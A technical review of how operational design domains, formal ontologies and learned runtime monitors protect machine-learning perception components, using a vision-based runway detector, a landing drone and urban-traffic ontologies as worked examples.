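# Formal environment constraints and learned monitors as protection for machine-learning components

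## Learned components, how they fail, and two ways to protect them

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Such components can be very accurate on average, but nobody can show that a large one is correct for every input, and in a car or an aircraft one wrong answer may cause an accident. Engineers protect systems against these errors in two main ways. The first is to specify the conditions in which the component may run, such as a range of altitudes or a type of road, and keep the system within them. The second is to add another program, also trained on data, that raises an alarm when an input looks unusual or an answer looks wrong. The two methods developed in separate research communities, and Dario,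 Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that each covers only part of the risk.

### A runway detector and its missing specification

One example is a vision-based landing system, which works out where an aircraft is from the position of the runway in a camera image. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, split the job into stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway, the system crops the image to that box, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and ordinary geometry calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners. From several kilometres away the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based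 Landing System*, an error of more than two pixels in the corners can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

For ordinary avionics software, engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them and test the code against them. The runway detector has no requirements of that kind, because nobody can restate "draw a box around the runway" as a rule about a million pixels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If "person" is used instead, the dictionary leads on to "human", which is no closer to anything a program can compute from an image. They conclude that the training dataset has to count as part of the specification, and so has to meet the same demands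 for correctness and completeness. Meeting those demands is still difficult, because a gap in a set of images is much harder to spot than a gap in a list of requirements.

Testing does not close the gap either. DO-178C, the standard for commercial airborne software, already treats testing as only one part of verification, since tests alone cannot show the absence of errors. One might hope for a statistical guarantee instead. Delseny and colleagues try a classical theorem that bounds the difference δ between a model's measured error rate and its error rate in operation. With the constants left out, the leading term is

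$$\delta \approx \sqrt{VC/N}$$

where N is the number of samples and VC measures how flexible the model is. For a deep network with a VC of 10^5, bringing δ down to 10^-5 takes about 10^15 samples. The public set of runway images that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, released holds about 110,000. Tighter bounds exist for some cases and need less data, but any bound of this type also presumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the images in operation, which is usually the thing in doubt.

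Certification standards do not yet fully cover machine-learning components. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that DO-178 does not account for a component's dependence on data. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, lists its machine-learning standard ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. This gap has led to interest in assurance at run time. If developers cannot show beforehand that a component is safe, they can surround it with simpler mechanisms that limit the damage.

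### Conditions, monitors and what an alarm costs

An *environment constraint* explicitly states the conditions under which a learned component may run, or under which its developers assume it will run. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the full set of conditions for which they designed it. The term comes from a standard for automated road vehicles, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it to cover the machine-learning part of a system separately from the whole. The ODD of the learned part can differ a good deal from that of the whole system. Torens and colleagues flew a drone to represent an air taxi, with a network to detect people on the landing site. The aircraft could fly from the ground up to 100 metres, but the network's ODD covered only 20 to 50 metres.

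For the runway detector, Cappi and colleagues define the core of the ODD as an approach cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Dario and colleagues also require that the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, that the aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway, and that it is daylight with no fog or rain.

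A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes a component in operation and accepts or rejects its inputs or outputs. An alarm should trigger a *recovery action*, such as dropping one image and waiting for the next, switching to a simpler controller, or abandoning the landing and going around. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats detection and recovery as parts of one mechanism, because an alarm alone does not remove the hazard.

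Learned monitors aim at one of two targets, and the literature often runs them together. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the component trained. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

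where f is the model, 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs and Ω gives the right answer for each. For a box around a runway, "right" needs a tolerance. Dario and colleagues divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the area that they cover together, and set the threshold for a match at 0.7. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the training data stay the same and the same inputs therefore remain OOD. (Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an image in which the network has found too few features relevant to the task, whether or not its answer turns out to be wrong.)

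A small count shows how to score a monitor. Suppose the detector processes 1,000 images and gets 200 wrong, which is close to the rate that Dario and colleagues measured without any monitor. A made-up monitor then sorts the images like this:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor accepts | 750 | 100 |
| Monitor rejects | 50 | 100 |

The monitor's *precision*, the share of rejected answers that are wrong, is 67% (100 of 150). Its *recall*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects, is 50% (100 of 200). The 50 right answers that it rejects are *false alarms*. *Availability*, the share of the time in which the component's correct answers are usable, falls from 80% to 75%, but the error rate among the accepted answers also falls, from 20% to about 12%.

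Guérin and colleagues treat recall below 100% as a threat to safety and precision below 100% as a loss of availability. A monitor that rejects every image has perfect recall, but it leaves the aircraft without a landing system. The harm from a false alarm depends on the recovery action. Losing a single image probably delays the system by a fraction of a second, while a needless go-around uses fuel and requires a second approach.

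### Three uses of an environment constraint

The rule that the aircraft stays within 4 degrees of the centreline can serve as a *design assumption*. Engineers generate training and test images within that limit, so every accuracy figure they report holds only there. Nothing on board enforces the rule. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft out to 6 degrees, the figures no longer apply and the crew gets no warning.

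The same rule can serve as an *operating limit*, which keeps the system out of situations where the condition would fail. Torens and colleagues confined their drone with a geofence, a virtual boundary around a small part of Cochstedt airport in Germany. The fence was itself a safety measure, and it also kept trees, streets and houses out of the images, so the network only had to handle a uniform airfield. Similarly, an airline could use the landing system only at approved runways.

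Lastly, the rule can be a *runtime check*. For every image, a program compares the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors with the permitted ranges, and rejects the image if any value falls outside them. Cappi and colleagues read the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 as making designers responsible for keeping a system inside its ODD and deactivating it elsewhere, which a design assumption alone cannot ensure.

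A runtime check on the ODD is itself a runtime monitor, because it observes the system and raises alarms, which can be false. The useful distinction is therefore between explicit rules about the world and patterns learned from data, rather than between constraints and monitors. An engineer can read the 4-degree rule, dispute it, and verify the few lines of code that implement it. An engineer has less to read in a learned monitor, and its quality depends on a dataset, as does the quality of the component it is meant to protect.

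Even this distinction is not always clear in practice. Torens and colleagues check the brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content of each image against both fixed limits and limits taken from the distribution of those values in the training images. They also set the ODD's altitude and speed ranges partly from the available training data, so some "rules about the world" are summaries of a dataset.

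### What can go wrong

The following classes separate failures that call for different defences.

| Failure class | Runway example |
| --- | --- |
| Condition outside the ODD | The aircraft approaches 8 degrees to one side of the centreline, or in fog |
| Changed appearance inside the ODD | On a clear day, low sun washes out the contrast between tarmac and grass |
| Unfamiliar content inside the ODD | A drag-racing strip with white markings lies beside the runway |
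| In-distribution error | On an ordinary approach in good light, the network draws the box far too short |
| Deliberately manipulated input | Someone lays white panels in a field to imitate runway markings |
| Sensor fault | The camera adds electronic noise, or the navigation receiver reports a false position |
| Wrong or incomplete specification | The specification ignores parallel runways, and the network boxes the wrong one |

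A change in how images look, which researchers call covariate shift, can make a detector perform much worse even when every stated condition holds. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same set of approaches with five image sources, some built from satellite photographs and some from flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four.

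Ferreira and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar content. One is an object for which the network has no label, such as a dog crossing in front of a car whose network never learned a class for dogs. The other is a known object in an unusual form or setting, such as an overturned truck.

In-distribution errors occur on inputs like those in the training data. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, an image classifier misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

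Dario and colleagues count manipulated images among the in-distribution errors, since the change can be invisible to a person. It makes sense to list them separately, though, because an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both the network and the monitor, whereas ordinary errors occur without anyone looking for them. Sensor faults should also have their own class, although Ferreira and colleagues classify them as covariate shift. A backup sensor can compensate for a camera fault but not for low sun. A false satellite position corrupts the ODD check, even though the image and the network's answer may be good.

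An incomplete specification is the hardest of these to catch at run time, because a check against the specification has the same gaps. The first version of the LARD runway dataset covered only airports with a single runway, yet airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Cappi and colleagues restricted the dataset because an object detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways is the intended one. If neither the operating limits nor the runtime check includes this restriction, an aircraft can approach a two-runway airport with every checked value in range.

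Terminology in this area is loose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, groups novel objects, noise, gradual drift and adversarial attacks under "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A detection rate for "OOD data" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these the testers used.

### Three regions that do not coincide

Of all the images the camera could produce, only some fit the ODD. Dario and colleagues treat the training distribution as a smaller set within the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data that represent the ODD. The model scope includes most of the training distribution and extends into the rest of the ODD.

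The ODD permits some conditions that the training distribution does not cover. The network may still be correct on these inputs, in which case an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises a false alarm. In-distribution errors occur inside the training distribution but outside the model scope, and they pass both an ODD check and a perfect OOD detector.

In practice, the sets do not nest as neatly as the drawing shows. When Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of the first LARD dataset with the approach cone, only 7,868 of them (64%) lay inside it, and they had to discard the rest for the nesting to hold. A model's scope can also extend beyond the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways inside their revised ODD, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in a band just outside it. Dario and colleagues leave out such successes because they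 hold that an image from outside the ODD should never reach the network.

Some of these outlines are also harder to locate than others. The ODD has precise limits, given in degrees and nautical miles, but an image alone may not show whether the aircraft is within them, so the runtime check needs other sensors. Model scope has an exact definition, but testing an image against it requires the right answer, which nobody has during a landing. The training distribution has no well-defined edge. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs already look different from the training data, yet the classifier still gets four in five of them right, and whether to call them out-of-distribution is a matter of choice.

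## Describing the environment formally, from ranges to ontologies

### Parameter ranges

The approach cone of the runway detector is one of the simplest formal descriptions of an environment. It has six parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, which Dario and colleagues set as follows:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
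| Descent angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
| Angle from the centreline | −4 to 4 degrees |
| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees |
| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees |

A program can check an approach against this table with twelve comparisons. But separate ranges work only if the limit on one parameter does not depend on the value of another, and often it does. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use the example of a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. An airliner can fly slowly near the ground but not at 35,000 feet, where the thin air gives too little lift at low speed. Their envelope is therefore an irregular six-sided region rather than the rectangle that separate ranges would give. Describing it takes inequalities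 that involve both parameters, such as a minimum speed that rises with altitude. The corners of the rectangle that lie outside the envelope are *infeasible corner cases*, where each value is permissible by itself but the combination is not.

Even a region with exact limits can be wrong. In the same example, a learned component assists during take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, and a reader can't tell from the limits whether the designers excluded them deliberately or forgot them.

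A missing parameter is harder to notice than a wrong limit. Kaakai and colleagues use *novelty* for data that satisfy every stated parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the ODD's description included one more. The approach cone has this problem when used alone. The LARD runway dataset does not record weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could check the cone but not their other conditions. An approach in fog at the correct angle would therefore count as inside the ODD.

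### Shared vocabularies

Some of the other conditions for landing describe relations between objects rather than quantities, such as "the aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway". Descriptions of road traffic consist largely of such statements, and engineers from different companies need to mean the same thing by them.

The usual starting point is a *taxonomy*, an agreed hierarchy of terms. ISO 34503 (2023), the road-vehicle standard for specifying ODDs, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. The 6-Layer Model divides an urban scene more finely, into the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes to either of these (such as roadworks), moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information.

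Engineers also need a language for saying which combinations of terms they permit. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) reviews several. The OpenODD project of ASAM, an association for automation and measurement standards, has an XML-based language for describing attributes such as the number of vehicles, their speeds and the road layout. Engineers can also use the language to define metrics for how much of an ODD their tests cover. Another proposal uses structured natural language, with statements that include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on something else. A made-up ODD in this style might include motorways, exclude roadworks, and include rain only where the speed limit is 80 km/h or lower.

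A program can compare a scene with such a list if somebody has already described the scene in the same terms. But it cannot infer from a hierarchy of terms alone that a scene falls under a term nobody has attached to it, or that two conditions in the ODD contradict each other.

### Description logic, rules and reasoners

An ontology adds definitions from which a program can draw conclusions. Many of those for road traffic use *description logic*, a family of formal languages less expressive than ordinary first-order logic. In exchange, a program can always determine, given enough time, whether a conclusion follows. The languages describe the world in terms of *individuals* (particular things, such as one car), *concepts* (sets of individuals) and *roles* (relations between two individuals). Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2024), in *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description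 Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*, give this small example:

$$\text{Driver} \equiv \text{Human} \sqcap \exists\,\text{drives}.\text{Vehicle}$$

$$\text{Driver} \sqcap \text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \bot$$

⊓ means the overlap of two sets, and "∃drives.Vehicle" is the set of things that drive at least one vehicle, so the first line defines a driver as a human who drives some vehicle. In the second line, ⊑ means "is a subset of" and ⊥ is the empty set, so nobody is a driver and a pedestrian at the same time.

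General statements like these form the *T-Box*, or terminological box. The *A-Box*, or assertional box, contains facts about individuals, for example that h is a human, v is a vehicle and h drives v. A *reasoner* is a program that combines the two to derive facts that are not in the A-Box, here that h is a driver and therefore not a pedestrian. An ontology *entails* a statement if the statement is true in every possible state of the world that fits the T-Box and the A-Box.

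A reasoner can also examine the T-Box without any facts. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) lists questions that engineers could ask it, such as whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together, or whether the scenario classes in a test plan cover every scenario. The answers would reveal some mistakes in a specification before anyone collects data, but the paper's evaluation did not include such questions.

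Description logic has trouble following the same individual from one moment to the next, so engineers often add *rules*, which are if-then statements with variables. One of the rules from 2022 concerns cyclists at zebra crossings. Under German traffic law a cyclist who stays in the saddle cannot claim the right of way that the crossing gives to people on foot. In simplified form, the rule has these conditions:

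- In one scene, a cyclist is on a lane that is not for vehicles, such as a pavement.
- In the next scene, the same cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing.
- A driver on the road there is on a path that intersects the cyclist's.

If all of them hold, the reasoner classifies the cyclist as using the crossing illegitimately.

To write the rule, Westhofen and colleagues had to define its terms. A bicyclist is a human who rides a bicycle, and "rides" means "is mounted on". They leave "mounted" undefined within the logic, as a *basic concept* that a person, a sensor or another program has to recognise in the data. Every chain of definitions in an ontology ends in basic concepts, so the reliability of the conclusions depends on how reliably those concepts are recognised.

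### From hazard factors to axioms

The cyclist rule belongs to the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology, which Westhofen and colleagues built on the 6-Layer Model and published as open source. By 2024 it had 1,449 axioms about 676 concepts and 213 roles. Earlier traffic ontologies mostly reflected what their developers thought relevant. This one starts from a list of *criticality phenomena*, which are circumstances associated with a higher risk to the people involved if the situation continues. An earlier catalogue describes about 300 of them in ordinary language, and the 2022 paper formalises 16.

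Engineers start with a phrase from the catalogue and consult traffic law, standards and domain experts to agree on what it means. They then write it as an axiom or rule and add any missing concepts. Some phrases are too vague to define exactly, so the method also allows approximations from below, which capture only some cases, and from above, which capture too many.

| Hazard factor | Formal version | Fit |
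| --- | --- | --- |
| Occluded pedestrian | An occlusion in which the hidden object is a pedestrian | Exact |
| Heavy rain | At least 10 mm per hour | Exact |
| Misconduct | Driving at night without lights, or the cyclist's offence above | Too narrow |
| Vulnerable road user with access to the road | A pedestrian or cyclist less than 4 metres from a driveable lane | Too broad |

Calling the definition of heavy rain "exact" overstates its precision, because the 10 mm limit is a choice. Westhofen and colleagues say that the boundary of heavy rain may not be sharp. Similarly, they count braking by a motor vehicle as strong only beyond 4.61 m/s², and in one of their examples the system missed a manoeuvre just below that limit.

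Description logic is also unsuited to geometric calculations, such as working out from angles and distances whether a parked van hides a child from a driver. Much of hazard recognition therefore happens in an ordinary Python program, which calculates facts such as "hides" or "is near" and writes them into the A-Box. The reasoner draws conclusions from these facts, the program checks whether these conclusions allow new calculations, and the two alternate until no new facts appear.

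### Results from drone recordings

Westhofen and colleagues tested the system on drone recordings of four German intersections. They used 16 short scenarios, which together covered about three minutes of traffic and 361 road users. Sampling these once a second gave 183 scenes. To limit computation, they used only hazard factors that the system can recognise within one scene, which excluded the cyclist rule. The reasoner inferred 114,922 instances, an average of 628 per scene.

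That number is a poor measure of danger, because between about 75% and 95% of the instances at each intersection involved traffic infrastructure hidden from some road user, which may be harmless. The more specific findings are more useful. For example, the system found several times as many hidden pedestrians per road user at one intersection as at two of the others.

Evidence that these factors precede conflicts is still limited. Seven of the eight car-pedestrian pairs with intersecting paths also had an occlusion at some point, but so did 846 of the 1,378 pairs without intersecting paths. The correlation between occlusion and intersecting paths was 0.04. Westhofen and colleagues separately examined one near-collision, in which the system found that something had blocked the view between the two road users until about three seconds before the danger began to increase. One case cannot show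 that the occlusion contributed to the near-collision.

The drone's view also makes the task easier than it would be in a car. The drone records the whole intersection from above, and the test treated its data as complete and correct. A car has to rely on a perception system that makes mistakes and views the intersection from one position, partly blocked by other traffic.

### Reasoning time

The 2022 paper reports that the reasoner used a lot of time and memory but gives no running times. The 2024 paper gives running times and introduces a query language for patterns over time, such as "find every x that comes up behind a parked vehicle y, then passes beside it, then ends up in front". The tests used simulated crossings, each 20 seconds long with ten time points per second, and ran on a fast desktop computer.

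The fastest query took 25.54 seconds, excluding data loading, which was longer than the duration of the traffic it analysed. Others took minutes to hours. A search for vehicles that changed lanes without signalling did not finish within ten hours on a crossing with 79 individuals. The query looks for combinations of three individuals, so the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of individuals. A quick first pass excluded 99.83% of them in under three minutes, but the remaining 960 each needed a full logical check at up to 200 time points.

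These times matter less for analysing recordings after a test drive, which is what Westhofen and colleagues intended, but they rule out the full ontology, in this form, as a check on a moving car. A vehicle in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, used a smaller ontology that reasoned only about road geometry, and other researchers have used reduced ontologies to analyse intersections while driving. The quick first pass is also promising, since on one simulated crossing it found every correct answer to all four test queries by itself.

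### Open and closed worlds

A description logic reasoner follows the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement may be true even if it is absent from the A-Box and the reasoner cannot derive it. An ordinary database follows the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything absent is false. For example, if a flight is not in an airline's booking database, the airline does not operate it. This difference matters for an ODD because many of its conditions require something to be absent, such as fog, a second runway or roadworks.

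Suppose a driving system may operate only in motorway scenes without roadworks. In description logic, with ¬ for "not", the permission could read:

$$\text{PermittedScene} \equiv \text{Scene} \sqcap \exists\,\text{has\_road}.\text{Motorway} \sqcap \neg\exists\,\text{contains}.\text{Roadworks}$$

The perception system reports a scene s with two cars and a road r, which it recognises as a motorway. It reports no roadworks. Does the ontology entail that s is a permitted scene?

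The facts do not entail that the scene is permissible, because entailment requires the statement to be true in every world that fits them. It is true if s contains only the two cars, but false if s also contains a roadworks site that nobody has reported. The reasoner cannot derive that the scene is forbidden either, so the answer is "unknown". Detecting more cars, signs and lane markings does not help, because none of them rules out an unreported roadworks site. The reasoner can therefore conclude that a scene is forbidden if the facts show it, but it can never conclude that a scene is permissible.

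The engineers can make scene s pass by adopting a closed-world assumption, which treats roadworks as absent whenever the A-Box contains none. However, a scene with real roadworks will then also pass if the perception system has failed to recognise them, perhaps because the barriers are of an unfamiliar type.

| On the road | In the A-Box | Open world | Closed world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No roadworks | No roadworks | Unknown | Permitted |
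| Roadworks, recognised | Roadworks | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Roadworks, not recognised | No roadworks | Unknown | Permitted |

The first and last rows have the same A-Box, so no method of reasoning can give them different answers. Under the closed-world assumption, the constraint is exactly as reliable as the roadworks detector, which is probably a neural network. If it is, the formal rule only moves the dependence on a learned component elsewhere.

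Engineers can assume that anything unlisted does not exist, but only for the parts of the world where they have a complete list. An up-to-date airport chart shows every runway, so it is reasonable to treat a runway missing from the chart as nonexistent. Engineers can also rely on another source to confirm that something is absent, such as a road operator who confirms that a section is free of roadworks. Safety then depends on how quickly the operator updates its records.

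Another approach is to use the answer "unknown". The 2024 paper gives a sample requirement under which a vehicle must adapt its speed wherever the absence of pedestrians is "not guaranteed". The vehicle then slows down without having to detect anyone, which reduces the danger of missing a pedestrian in a carnival costume, an example from the 2022 paper. The drawback is reduced availability, because the vehicle always drives slowly if the system can never establish that pedestrians are absent. Some researchers attach probabilities to ontologies to get a more graded answer. How a running system senses its conditions is a separate problem.

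### Selecting and tracing training data

Many of these difficulties are smaller before deployment. Engineers can leave a reasoner running overnight, and a dataset often comes with reliable labels for conditions that a vehicle would have to sense. Simulator images, for instance, are labelled with an exact position and attitude.

Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of the LARD runway dataset with the approach cone and found that only 7,868 lay inside it, so about a third of the dataset did not represent the ODD. They discarded the images outside the cone and split the rest by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put nearly the same images in both the training and validation sets. This left 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. The cone has no parameter for what a runway looks like, so thousands of images can lie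 inside it and still show only 27 runways.

Rabe proposes tracing in both directions between an ODD and a dataset. The ODD becomes a set of scenarios, each combining possible movements of the vehicle and other road users with a description of the surroundings. Logical conditions remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. A *support function* assigns to each scenario the images or recordings that show it. Tracing from scenarios to data reveals gaps in the dataset, while tracing back reveals data unnecessary for the ODD. Rabe suggests checking whether the dataset covers the ODD, whether each scenario has a minimum number of examples, and whether their distribution is unbiased.

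The result depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the ODD. If they split each of the six parameters of the approach cone into three intervals, they get 729 combinations, and the 7,868 LARD images inside the cone average about eleven per combination. With ten intervals per parameter, there are a million combinations, and the same images cover less than 1% of them. Engineers cannot derive the right division from the logic, because it depends on how quickly the network's accuracy changes from one interval to the next.

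Rabe promises in the abstract that datasets can be made much smaller without a loss of performance. The paper leaves the experiments that would test this, on three public driving datasets, to future work.

Data can also shape the ODD. In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues suppose that there are too few recordings from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. The component around it must still handle the lower airfields by other means. They also warn that a range check cannot find some errors. For example, an altitude of 3,000 metres entered as 3,000 feet is still within the permitted range.

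Definitions can also keep labels consistent. Herrmann, Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, start from the premise that a robust safety strategy for a neural-network driving function needs a detailed description of the environment in which it will operate. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason. A manufacturer might show that its detector misses acceptably few pedestrians, but the figure holds only for what the people labelling the test images counted as a pedestrian. If they left out people in wheelchairs, as the dictionary definition does, the figure does not apply to wheelchair users. The traffic ontology defines a pedestrian as a human who is not driving a vehicle. Whether that includes a wheelchair user depends on whether a wheelchair counts as a vehicle, but the definition makes this question explicit,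 so someone can settle it before labelling starts.

### Human descriptions and learned domains

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that all this effort is worthwhile. People write an ODD in terms they find relevant, such as fog, road markings and types of road user. A network processes arrays of numbers, and the limits within which it works may not correspond to any of those terms. In their illustration, the object detector YOLOv5 labels a piece of street art on a building as a bus. Few engineers would have listed painted walls as a difficult condition for a city car. Fog may impair a particular network much less than it impairs a human driver, or much more. Ryan and McDermid expect that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will close a few gaps at best, and at worst will give engineers false confidence.

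They also cite the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a test car with an automated driving system hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, lost the information about the person's path, and did not warn the distracted safety driver.

The traffic ontology classifies a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, because a bicyclist has to be mounted on the bicycle. But the reasoner can only reach that conclusion if the perception system reports a human, a bicycle and that the human is not riding it. In Tempe the perception system could not settle on a classification, so a better definition would not have helped at that moment. The crash is weaker evidence against using formal descriptions to choose data. A search of the training set for people on foot with bicycles might have found too few, although this is a guess, since Ryan and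 McDermid do not describe the car's training data.

The runway detector that did well only on images from its own simulator supports their point more directly. An engineer who knew about this failure could add the image source to the ODD, but nobody would have derived the need for it from a description of landing.

Another objection is that any list of concepts will be incomplete, because new kinds of objects and behaviour can appear in city traffic without warning. In their survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), Manas and Paschke find that rule-based ontologies work well in structured settings such as intersections but struggle with situations their developers did not foresee. Building them by hand also takes a lot of work, which shared ontologies and language models may reduce. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving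 Systems* (2025) also names coverage and dynamic behaviour as limitations of existing ontologies.

One reply to both objections is to choose a narrower domain. Motorways have strict rules and few kinds of road user, and Westhofen and colleagues think that engineers could model them comparatively quickly. The geofence around the landing drone also narrowed the domain. A narrow domain gives the network fewer chances to fail and lets a test set of a given size cover more of that domain. It also makes the system less useful, and it does not close the gap that Ryan and McDermid describe, since even a motorway bridge can have street art on it.

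Westhofen and colleagues address the problem of open-endedness through systematic hazard analysis. They assume that hazard factors are finite in number and that each leaves traces in traffic data. Analysts search recordings for conflicts, such as emergency braking, and check whether a known factor explains each one. If none does, they add a new factor to the ontology. As unexplained conflicts become rarer, the list approaches completeness. The finiteness assumption rests on a comparison with human driving skills, and a decline in unexplained conflicts cannot rule out a rare factor or one that does not exist yet, so the ontology also needs maintenance after deployment.

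This procedure could also miss factors that confuse only the network, however long the analysts search. This limit bears on the objection from Ryan and McDermid. The analysis deliberately looks for hazards that do not depend on how the driving system works, and recordings of human drivers contain few conflicts caused by street art because people do not mistake it for a bus.

Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model for its real limits. Engineers would still use the human description to design the network and collect data. After training, they would find the conditions in which the model works, compare those conditions with the ODD, and analyse the differences as hazards. They would retrain only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to reduce the risk, such as adding another sensor or lowering the speed.

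An ontology could still be useful as a vocabulary for recording what the probing finds. For example, "The detector fails on wet tarmac in low sun" can become an axiom. But whatever the street art has in common with a bus may have no name, and engineers cannot write a rule about it until they find one. Ryan and McDermid expect translating the network's internal values into real-world terms to be hard, and they say they do not know how feasible the whole approach is. Retraining may also change the network's limits, and engineers would then have to repeat the probing and revise the safety measures that depended on it.

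## Checking the stated conditions while the system runs

Engineers can take weeks to select training data with an ODD, but keeping an aircraft within the same ODD during flight requires a program that continually reads the sensors and checks whether the conditions still hold. For physical quantities such as altitude, this program can be very simple.

### From a range to an alarm

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, built a monitor of this kind for the drone that looked for people on a landing site. An engineer enters the ODD in a modelling tool, which exports it as a text file. For altitude, the file contains a lower limit of 20 metres, an upper limit of 50 metres, and warning limits at 25 and 45 metres. A script translates the file into RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola specification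 declares each stream as an *input* and adds *triggers*, which are conditions that raise an alarm when they are true. The script generates four triggers for altitude:

| Condition | Alarm |
| --- | --- |
| alt < 200 | Below the lower limit |
| alt < 205 | Close to the lower limit |
| alt > 225 | Close to the upper limit |
| alt > 230 | Above the upper limit |

These numbers are 180 higher than those in the ODD because the drone's log gives altitude above sea level, and the airfield is at about 180 metres. The log also uses millimetres, and a person has to tell the program which of the log's many columns corresponds to the ODD's "flight altitude". Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. If someone entered an offset of 170 metres instead of 180, the monitor would accept flights between 10 and 40 metres above the ground and give no sign of a fault. Forgetting to convert the millimetres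 would be easier to catch, because the alarm would sound constantly.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues ran the generated rules on logs from the drone and from simulated Boeing 737 flights. In the simulated flights, a script set the autopilot's targets outside a separate ODD. The rules flagged the violations. This confirms that the translation works, although comparing a number with a limit is easy.

On the drone itself, Torens and colleagues ran the checks during flight:

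1. A flight controller sends position, speed and attitude to an onboard computer. The computer subtracts the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite altitude to get the height above the ground.
2. The ODD monitor compares height, speed and camera angle with their limits. It also checks that the drone is inside its geofence and within a "tube" around the planned route, and a timer raises an alarm if the drone takes too long to reach the next waypoint.
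3. Meanwhile, the neural network draws boxes around people in the camera image, and another monitor measures four properties of the same image, such as its brightness.
4. A safety switch marks the boxes as trustworthy only if both monitors accept.
5. The operator on the ground sees the video with the boxes and verdicts drawn on it. In the full design, a pilot also gets a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds, and decides whether to abort.

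### Switching to a simpler system

This chain follows a pattern from ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully in advance. The *complex function*, here the neural network, operates in normal conditions. A *safety monitor* checks for violations of preset limits. When it detects one, a *switch* transfers control to a simpler *recovery function* that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Rather than prove that the network is always right, the engineers have to show that the monitor reacts in time and that the recovery function can take over from whatever state the aircraft is in by then.

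Most systems built on the standard are control systems, in which the monitor checks whether the complex function's outputs would take the aircraft into an unsafe state. This check works less well for a network that detects people. If the network misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty landing site, so the monitor has nothing to reject. Torens and colleagues also apply the pattern to inputs, and distrust any answer the network gives outside the conditions they designed it for.

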